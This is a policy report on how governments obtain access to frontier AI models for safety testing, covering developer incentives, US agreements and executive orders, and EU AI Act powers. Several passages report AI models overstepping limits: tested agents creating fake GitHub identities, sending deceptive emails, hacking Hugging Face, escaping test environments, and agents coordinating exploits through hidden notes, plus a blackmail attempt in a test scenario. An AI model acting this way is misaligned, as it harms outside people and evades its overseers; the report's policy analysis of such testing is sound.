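An agency can shorten the delay by preparing its tests early and running them alongside the company's own. Some conflict will remain, because an extra week of testing benefits the public but loses the company sales. The company stands to lose most from a delay when its model is far ahead of the competition, which is also when a government has the most reason to test it.

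### Showing a model to a regulator

Suppose testers find that a released model's filters fail against a determined attacker. If the testers work for UK AISI, they can tell the developer, which can then repair the filters. If they work for the EU AI Office, the developer has itself supplied what may be evidence that it broke the AI Act, and the Commission can fine it.

This is the most likely explanation for the reluctance towards the AI Office that RUSI reports, but it is an inference, since RUSI's commentary names no company and gives no example. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos 5 to ENISA, which cannot fine the company, fits the explanation. However, ENISA is a cybersecurity agency, which makes it a natural recipient for a model with strong hacking abilities.

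Showing a model to an institute with no powers of its own is safer for a company, but still carries some risk because the institute belongs to a government that has other powers. CAISI's parent department issued the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic after a disagreement over a suspected security flaw. RUSI does not connect the order with CAISI's tests, but a company deciding what to show CAISI still has to consider who else in the government might hear about it. A written finding could also be used as evidence in a later lawsuit that the company knew of a danger.

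When companies do not know what the rules require, it is less convincing to argue that a company which obeys the law has little to fear, or that a clean result from a regulator is worth more than one from an institute. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, reported that Smith, Microsoft's president, described that policy as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". The EU's powers, by contrast, rest on a published statute, so a company can at least find out in advance what the regulator may do.

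A research institute can promise to use what it learns only for research and repairs, but a regulator that promised this would be giving up part of its job. The Ada Lovelace Institute complains that UK AISI has no link to a regulator. Such a link would give UK AISI's findings more force, but developers might then show it less, at least as long as sharing remained voluntary.

### Reputation and the telling of results

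A report that a model "attempted blackmail" sounds alarming even if the model did so only once, in a scenario testers invented to tempt it. The company cannot control what an agency publishes or how newspapers retell it, and people may keep believing an early mistake. Charnock and colleagues mention reputational damage as a risk of deeper access, though this too is the researchers' account, not a company's statement.

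The same researchers point out that testers can also overestimate a danger, and that more time and information make this less likely, because testers can rerun doubtful tests and interpret them properly. A developer that fears an unfair result therefore has a reason to give testers more access. It can also reasonably ask to see a draft to correct factual errors and remove details that would help attackers.

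Some companies may want more than this, such as a veto over the conclusions or the right to publish only the favourable parts. No procedure can grant these and keep the test independent. If a result is accurate but unfavourable, the company's interest in keeping it quiet conflicts with the public's interest in knowing it.

### Rivals that do not submit

Developers may hold back from a government test even if they think it worthwhile, because each risks losing ground to a rival that skips it. For example, two developers might be about to release similar models when a test would delay each by four weeks. If both submit, neither gains on the other, but if only one does, its rival has the market to itself for those four weeks. Competing releases can come this close together. Kelly notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September 2026.

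A company that cooperates may also attract more control than one that keeps quiet. By May 2026 Anthropic had shared Mythos with the US government, and the White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from offering it to more companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and UK AISI, but Kahn writes that the government examined OpenAI's plans to widen access less closely. Anthropic had also publicised Mythos's hacking abilities, so sharing the model may not have caused the difference, but other developers could still take the case as a warning against cooperating.

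This is a good argument against a scheme that only some companies join, but it does little to justify opposing testing itself, since no developer would lose ground to another if all had to submit. Sacks, however, feared that the voluntary scheme would become compulsory. A company cannot consistently complain that its rivals escape testing and also oppose any rule that would include them. Even a compulsory national scheme would leave a gap if it did not reach developers in other countries.

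RUSI favours shared standards as a step short of compulsion. Developers now negotiate their terms with governments separately, so some face more pressure than others. A common standard would give each company a stronger basis for refusing excessive demands. If a hesitant company's rivals had accepted the same terms, an agency could also show this more easily.

### Telling a fixable reason from a conflict of interest

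An agency usually cannot tell which of a developer's reasons is the real one. A company that dislikes delay or bad publicity might cite theft instead, because theft is a respectable concern. One way to find out is to remove the stated reason and see whether the company changes its mind. The agency can offer to work on the company's own machines if the company is worried about its weights, or to keep a finding private until the fault is repaired if it is worried about leaks. A developer that turns down every such offer probably has another reason.

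Procedures can ease much of the worry about theft, leaks and staff time, although no procedure is certain to stop a careless or dishonest employee. They help less with delay, and very little with a company's wish to keep bad results from its customers or evidence from a regulator. Only a rule that applies to every developer would remove the fear of falling behind rivals.

Hurel and colleagues treat outside access as a security problem. Their report sorts the dangers into seven categories, from model theft to testers who keep their access after a test ends, and proposes technical, procedural and contractual protections for developers and testers. Google, which has its own models to protect, funded the work, and staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops behind the report. The funding does not make the protections less useful. But Hurel and colleagues deliberately left out access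 by government regulators, so the report does not address the legal conflict that better security cannot solve.

### Why companies cooperate anyway

Companies often invite outside tests that no law requires. Charnock and colleagues conclude from this that the benefits of giving testers more access might outweigh the drawbacks. But most of these tests involved limited access and little time, so they show only that companies find shallow tests worthwhile. That is little help to an agency that wants to fine-tune a model or examine its activations.

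The simplest benefit of outside testing is free expertise. Outside testers bring methods that the company's staff may lack, and they can find faults before an attacker or a customer does. A company that knows its model's abilities more accurately can also better decide when and how to release it.

Government testers may have classified knowledge as well. Under Executive Order 14409, US agencies are to share their secret assessments of hacking ability with developers "as appropriate". How much a company learns will depend on which agency it deals with and how broadly officials interpret that phrase. Kahn notes that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information, so a company that wants to learn about foreign hacking tools would probably do better with the NSA.

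Public trust is harder to measure. In a Future of Life Institute poll released in May 2026, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% thought it should have the power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns about the dangers of AI, and the poll does not show that voters would choose a tested model over an untested one. But it suggests that a developer that refused all testing would find few defenders, even in the party more associated with light regulation.

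Taking part can also give developers inside knowledge and business. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large developers have read the US government's unpublished framework for reviewing models, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Under the executive order, participating developers can help the government choose which trusted partners get early access to a covered model.

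RUSI argues that early-access status can help a company win government contracts and keep competitors out. It also argues that a company the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk, as happened to Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, has little leverage to refuse a request for access. This is RUSI's analysis, and it does not quote any company saying it shared a model to win a contract. If the analysis is right, the most willing developers will be those that want to sell to the government, and they may give a large customer such as the United States better access than they give a smaller country's institute with equally good testers.

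## Getting access by voluntary agreement

A developer that is willing to cooperate must still agree with the agency on exactly what it will open, to whom and for how long. They often record this in a memorandum of understanding, which mostly states intentions and may give neither side much to enforce in court. The wording still matters, because when the company is busy with an approaching launch, an agency with a written promise is in a better position than one that can only refer to an informal conversation.

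### What an agreement has to settle

If an agency tests a model on its badly protected server for a week and the developer then swaps in a newer version, the agency can no longer combine the scores from before and after the change. An agreement should therefore give each version a fixed name, require the developer to announce changes, and say which changes entitle the agency to test again. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first US agreements, from 2024, promised access to "major new models". A developer could argue that a modest upgrade is not a major new model, even if it makes the model much better at hacking.

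The agreement should also specify how finished the model must be. In August 2026, US officials encouraged companies to submit models close to public release instead of early ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A nearly finished model behaves much as the public version will, but by then the company has probably set a launch date and has little time to fix problems the testers find. An agency with enough staff could ask for an early version to look for dangerous skills and a late one to check the safeguards.

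Another term is whether the agency gets a version of the model with its safeguards off. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, said in its May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers "frequently" give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that they sometimes do not. An agency that also wants to test the safeguards needs the ordinary version too.

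If an agency has 30 days to test a model and spends the first six waiting for working accounts, it loses a fifth of its time. The testing period should start when the agency can run its first test, and pause whenever the developer's service is down. The agency may also want access after release, which CAISI's agreements allow, because some faults are found only when the public starts using a model.

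CAISI's agreements support testing in classified facilities. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they give feedback through TRAINS, a task force of officials who specialise in AI and national security. This brings in experts on weapons and hacking whom a small centre could not employ. But a developer that signs with one agency may be showing its model to several. The developer will probably want a list of those agencies and a rule on whether any of them may use what they see to enforce the law.

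The two sides also have to decide who owns the results. The agency will want to keep its test questions because it plans to use them on other models. The company will want to control any transcript that reveals the model's raw reasoning or a way to bypass its filters. Both have a claim to the scores. NIST's announcement does not mention ownership, and Executive Order 14409 does not settle it.

If an agreement does not mention publication, the results will probably stay secret. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. An agency could ask for the right to publish its main findings after giving the company, say, ten days to point out errors and dangerous details. This would keep the company from blocking publication, but the government still could. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible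 Time* reports that CAISI's reports stopped because the government told the agency to pause them.

Companies will probably resist most on the terms for what happens after a test finds a serious problem. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the developer to decide whether to fix a fault or delay a release. An agency can still ask for a named contact, a deadline for a reply, and a promise to hold the release until both sides have repeated the test. The agency should also say in advance which other departments it will warn, because a company that learns afterwards that its results went to an export-control office will probably be less open next time.

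Testing a model may itself do harm. In July 2026, two models that UK AISI was testing, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. An agreement for a test like this should specify who can stop it, who tells the victims and who pays for any damage.

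### How the American agreements grew

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Both survived the change of president, but CAISI renegotiated them to fit the Commerce Secretary's directions and the new administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

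On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. That is a respectable number for such a small office, but it is hard to interpret because it appears to include tests of models already on sale, and NIST did not break it down by company, length or depth of access. The government could easily learn less from forty short tests of a model's outputs than from ten tests that included fine-tuning.

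Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major US frontier developer now took part, but Meta was not among the five companies. The article also notes that CAISI lacks permanent legal standing, because Congress has not passed any of the draft laws that would establish it. A later administration could therefore probably close the centre or give it other work without asking Congress, which would leave nobody to carry out the tests the companies had agreed to.

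### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Four weeks after CAISI's announcement, Executive Order 14409 created a second route to the same companies' models. This route covers only the models' hacking ability, and the NSA has the leading role. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to set it up. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, but the order does not specify how the new route relates to CAISI's agreements.

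The three departments first build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for advanced hacking ability, and set a threshold on it. Because the threshold is secret, a developer cannot run the benchmark to check whether its model passes, but it can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.

The NSA's director then decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order provides no way to appeal the decision, but it also imposes no duty based on it.

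A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Many news reports describe this as 30 days before public release, but access can start much earlier than that. If a developer plans to give a model to selected partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government could have it from 1 September, three months before the public. If the period were counted back from public release, it would never begin for a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved partners.

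Gizmodo described the draft that President Trump declined to sign in May as offering access up to 90 days before a model's "wider release". If that paraphrase is accurate, the final version may have shortened the government's early access by less than the change from 90 days to 30 suggests. However, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offers two days has also followed the order.

Developers and officials then choose the trusted partners together, but the order does not say what qualifies a company as one.

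The bar on compulsory licensing at the end of section 3 limits only what officials can do under that section. Section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers, so the government may still be able to block a release under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export-control law against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order.

Section 5 also says that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If an official leaked a company's secrets, the company could not sue under the order's confidentiality provisions. It would need a signed agreement or some other law, so developers have good reason to insist on detailed terms before handing anything over.

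### The framework that outsiders cannot read

The order left most practical terms to a "voluntary framework" that officials were to design with developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and the White House announced on 3 August that it had met its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the document with a larger group of companies. They had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), although the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold.

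Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". The order, by contrast, mentions only hacking ability and does not distinguish closed models from open ones. During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the government would carry out the review. A company might welcome the logs, but it may not know whom to contact when those officials disagree.

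Leaving open-weight models out of an access agreement makes some sense, since anyone can download and test a model once its weights are public. But the government then gets no look at an open model before its release, when a warning would help most, because a developer cannot recall published weights. The leading open models are Chinese in any case. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the scheme relies on companies that want to stay in the US government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that."

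Critics of the secrecy hold a range of political views. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that the public would learn neither the criteria nor the reasoning behind a result. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement "de facto licensing". In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying that the country could not regulate such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

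There are reasons to keep some details secret. Publishing the threshold would reveal to foreign developers which hacking skills worry the NSA, and publishing a list of secure sites would help thieves. Neither reason applies to how long a review lasts, whether a company may see the findings, or what makes a firm a trusted partner. A White House official defended the secrecy to Axios by saying that the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified, which is true but does not explain why these details should be secret.

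### Who checks the NSA's threshold

Suppose the NSA sets the threshold too high, and a model that can break into hospital networks falls just below it. The developer learns that its model is not covered. Nobody outside the process knows the threshold, so nobody can point out the mistake until someone misuses the model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects mainly that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government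 agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

The assessors could check the secret benchmark without making it public, which answers the usual objection to outside review. But they would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the Defense Department pays them and the NSA belongs to that department. They would probably catch a technical error in the benchmark, but they might be slower to object if officials set the threshold to favour a company or avoid offending one. The Federation concedes that the extra step would take time and money, and a 30-day window leaves little time.

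Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would go further and put the oversight in a civilian agency, where outsiders could question it. That would ease the problem of the NSA checking its own work. But a civilian agency would still need the NSA's knowledge of hacking, so it might rely on the same threshold.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some.

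Each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have set minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review whether it has kept to the accord. The controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

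None of these commitments that carry a date gives a government tester access to a model. The company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor with good access might still find things that a government test would miss, since it could examine the company's procedures as well as its models. The accord also covers Meta and Nvidia, which have no announced agreement with CAISI, but Microsoft, which has one, did not sign. The table compares the three arrangements.

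| | CAISI agreements | Framework under Executive Order 14409 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | August 2024, extended May 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | No public list | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI) |
| Who examines the model | CAISI, with testers from other agencies | Officials from several agencies | An auditor hired by the company |
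| When | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No date for finishing the audit |
| What is public | A summary | The order, but not the framework | The accord and its deadlines |

### Promises that companies kept late or not at all

The British government found early on that a vague promise of access is of little use. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. He did not say how early the access would come or which models it would cover.

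In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given UK AISI access to their newest models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed something close to pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to do. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies could not jump through hoops in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

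Clark described practical difficulties, which Anthropic seems to have overcome quickly, since it gave UK AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before the model's release that June. Clegg objected to the arrangement itself. An agreement between governments to share one set of tests might resolve his objection, but better technology would not. Meta was also not one of the three companies in Sunak's announcement, so it is not clear that it had broken a specific promise.

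Companies that have honored voluntary agreements for years can still stop providing access. UK AISI had access to earlier Mythos models before release, but not to Mythos 5.1. An agreement between a company and a foreign agency also does little to protect the agency's access if the company's own government asks it to withhold models, as the White House reportedly did in September 2026.

An agency can make such failures easier to see. It can ask the company to name the next model it will share and when, and to agree that both sides will state publicly whether the test took place before release. The company could still refuse to share the model, but it could not let the public assume that a test had happened.

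### Models that stay inside the company

Most voluntary schemes set their timing relative to a model's release. A company can use a model internally for months before that, to write code, run experiments or train the next model, and may decide never to release it. The executive order counts back 30 days from the date a developer gives the model to trusted partners, so a developer that does not plan to do this has no date to count from.

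Unreleased models have caused harm outside the companies that made them. By August 2026 OpenAI had confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Nolan, OpenAI's security researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents (models that act on their own over many steps) were working on security tasks in the evaluation of an unreleased model. The agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and later used it to share partial exploits and divide up the work. A government test shortly before release would have come too late to prevent this.

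The gap may be growing. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies hold internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If companies did hold back their strongest models, a scheme that sets the timing of access by a model's release date would give governments access only to the weaker ones.

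The existing arrangements leave some room for the government to examine models earlier. The executive order lets developers ask about models still under development, and CAISI has tested models that remained unreleased, though its partners may have planned to release them later. One reported term of the August framework limits employees' access during the review, which Nolan reads as possibly restricting the company's own staff. Even if so, the limit would apply for at most 30 days, near the end of a model's time inside the company.

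An agreement could instead start the testing period when the company first lets a model act on its own inside company systems, or when the model reaches a set score on the company's hacking tests. Either trigger would cover models that are never released publicly. But the agency would have to rely on the company to report this honestly, whereas anyone can see a public release. Developers also produce many internal versions, and testing them all would overwhelm an agency the size of CAISI. A fixed schedule, under which the company shows its most capable internal model every three months, would be easier to check and make the workload predictable. The company might object that this reveals its unannounced progress to a government that is also a customer.

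### The case for voluntary terms

The main advantage of voluntary access is that it can begin at once. UK AISI and CAISI tested frontier models for years while the EU waited for its powers to take effect. NIST says it drafted its agreements to be flexible so that it could respond quickly to advances in AI. A law that listed the kinds of access might be out of date before an agency could use it.

Willing companies may also be more useful. Testers need engineers to explain why a tool failed or which version performs best, and a company ordered to hand over a model could supply only what the order lists. Developers have given CAISI models without safeguards, though no statute required it. Much of this help would be hard to compel, although a company facing a legal demand might become more willing to help voluntarily.

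The American experience is weaker evidence for voluntary terms than it looks, because the companies had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. In late June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). This was only weeks after the export-control order against Anthropic. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the system amounts to soft compliance, since a company can't really refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk.

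If she is right, a company cannot freely decline, as it could under a truly voluntary scheme, and it cannot read the rules or appeal, as it normally could under a statute. In a letter to the White House, five Democratic senators complained about changing, ad hoc instructions and asked for the criteria it uses to judge models.

The leading developers disagree on what should replace the current terms. According to Yicai, OpenAI wants Congress to set a single national standard that overrides state laws. Google proposes an independent body, backed by the industry and supervised by the government, to verify voluntary safety audits. Anthropic supports compulsory testing and giving the government power to block dangerous models. It has had a voluntary agreement since 2024 and has also been the target of the government's harshest intervention.

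## Getting access by law

The EU AI Office can use four articles of the AI Act when it wants to examine a closed model. Article 91 covers requests for information, Article 92 testing, Article 93 required changes and Article 101 fines. Unlike a voluntary agreement, which a developer can let lapse, these articles apply for as long as the developer sells models in the EU. By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly used only Article 91.

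The powers formally belong to the Commission, but the AI Office carries out most of the work. National authorities enforce much of the Act, but the law firm Orrick (2024) points out that only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A testing institute in France or Germany therefore cannot use these powers itself.

### Asking for information

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission ask a provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) for the documents the Act already requires it to keep. The Commission can also ask for anything else it needs to check compliance, such as full records of the company's own hacking tests. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the Commission wants and set a deadline. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Office can also prompt a request. Lawyers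 may answer for the company, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

Press reports disagree about what happens if a company does not reply. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request is enough for a fine. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a second request, with a fine only if the company ignores that too. Both are probably right, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, but the Commission seems to have chosen to send a second request before imposing one. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company that ignores a simple request risks no fine until the Commission repeats the request as a formal decision. If the AI Office has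 borrowed this practice, a company that stays silent gains little more than a few weeks.

### Testing the model

The Office must request documents before it evaluates a model under Article 92 to check compliance. It can skip that step if it is investigating a risk to the whole Union. Either way, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Under the implementing regulation of July 2026, a European Commission decision demanding access must name the technical means, the components and the time limit, and it may set a minimum connection speed. Without a minimum speed, a reluctant company could formally comply but make the connection too slow for the test. Ruling out a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 trials takes 300,000 trials without an occurrence, which would last three and a half days at one trial a second but almost seven months at one a minute.

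The Commission can ask for access to the computers that host the model and for the ability to change the system's state during an interaction. The access can match what the company's employees have, so if the engineers use a version with its safeguards off, the Commission can demand that version. The regulation does not specify whether a company must build one if it doesn't already exist. The Commission may also order the company to switch off any logs that would record the tests.

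Article 92 lets the Commission appoint outside experts to do the testing. The Office will probably need them, because its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can choose the experts from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff, and contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months.

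Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by testing them for developers, so a very strict reading of independence would leave the Commission with experts who had no inside experience of these models. The company may object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection proves beyond doubt that the expert does not meet the criteria.

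### Requiring changes and imposing fines

Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for measures against a systemic risk only after the Office has tested the model and the results have raised a serious and substantiated concern. If the provider offers commitments during a dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

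The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools but sees a way around it. A company can say that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses another one. The Office would then have to start again with the new model.

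Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Refusing access is a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission can fine a company for keeping testers out even if the model turns out to be harmless.

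Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information or access, restarts the five-year period, but the total can't exceed ten years, excluding time in court. The company can ask the Court of Justice of the EU to cancel or reduce the fine, although the Court may also increase it.

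### Models that are not yet on the market

The Act does not clearly give the Commission the power to evaluate models before release, although Stan's August article also reports that it can. Article 92 does not mention release, but Article 2 excludes from the Act any research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point. The Article 2 exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", by which the Act means a planned trial of an AI system outside the laboratory. A model that breaks out of a closed test does not obviously fit that description.

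The Commission reads its powers more broadly. It told Tech Policy Press, which published Soares's article, that a provider must assess and reduce serious risks from the start of the model's main training until its retirement. The interim measures give this view some support, because a power to stop a model from reaching the market would be of little use if the Commission could never act before then. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not reached a clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market.

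A duty to behave well during development does not by itself oblige a company to let inspectors in at that stage. Once a model is on the EU market, the Commission has a good case for asking how the company tested and contained it beforehand. If the Commission demanded to test an unreleased model, it would be relying on a reading of the law that no court has confirmed. An official who needs such access should therefore plan to negotiate for it. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, seems to have taken a similar approach in October, when she urged companies to release new models only after successful safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

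Under the Act, any supply of a model for use in the EU in the course of business, paid or free, counts as placing it on the market. A company that gives selected European customers early access has therefore probably placed the model on the market, even if it never releases the model to the public.

### What the Commission has used since August

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office had sent its first requests, those of 24 August, to some developers of "the most advanced" models. She said the Commission wanted to know how these companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, adds that companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

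Some reports merged these requests with a larger batch. Euractiv says that the Commission also wrote to more than 30 AI companies about copyright and the summaries of training data that the Act requires. The Commission questioned a smaller group about safety, and Virkkunen said it had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) refers to requests to dozens of companies after a series of incidents, which could leave the impression that the Commission had questioned all of them about safety.

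The Commission confirmed the requests on 14 October, when Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin, "Our AI Office has started enforcing these rules" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). She said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, but did not name any company.

By then the Office was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the case raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

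The Commission may next open proceedings that could end in a fine. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. Lawyers had objected in October that the Act exempts research, so the first large case may depend on the same question as pre-release access.

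The Commission has not announced any demand for access to a model under Article 92. The enforcement power is only four months old, and under the Act the Office is expected to request documents before model access when it checks compliance. Still, agencies have run dozens of tests under voluntary agreements, while the most detailed access rules of any Western government have so far led only to letters and replies.

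### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further than the articles by asking signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders test a model for serious risks. Signatories may skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody suitable. After release, they are to give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and the disclosure of security flaws.

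The company can choose public institutes or private firms as evaluators, so the Code does not guarantee that any government will take part. Use of the exceptions can also be disputed, because the company is the first to judge whether its new model is as safe as the old one.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral have signed the Code. When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. Breaking the Code is not in itself an offence, but following it is the simplest way for a company to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The Commission also takes a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it complies. The Commission warns in its guidelines for providers that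 such companies may face more requests for information and access, because the Office will know less about what they do.

The Office can therefore use Article 91 to ask a signatory of the Code which outsiders tested a model, what access they had, and, if there were none, why not. The August requests asked about evaluators' access, which suggests that the Office has started to do this.

### Legal routes outside the EU

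Few other laws give a government access to a model. Most require the developer to describe its own tests.

| Law | What developers must provide | Does the state get to test the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (October 2023 to January 2025) | Reports on training, security and test results | No |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports | No |
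| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | No |
| China's generative AI rules (since August 2023) | Security assessment and filing before public launch | Yes, for services offered to the public |
| Britain | No dedicated AI statute | No |

President Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and how the models had performed in adversarial tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, ending the duty after less than fifteen months. A legal obligation created by executive order can therefore disappear as quickly as a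 voluntary promise.

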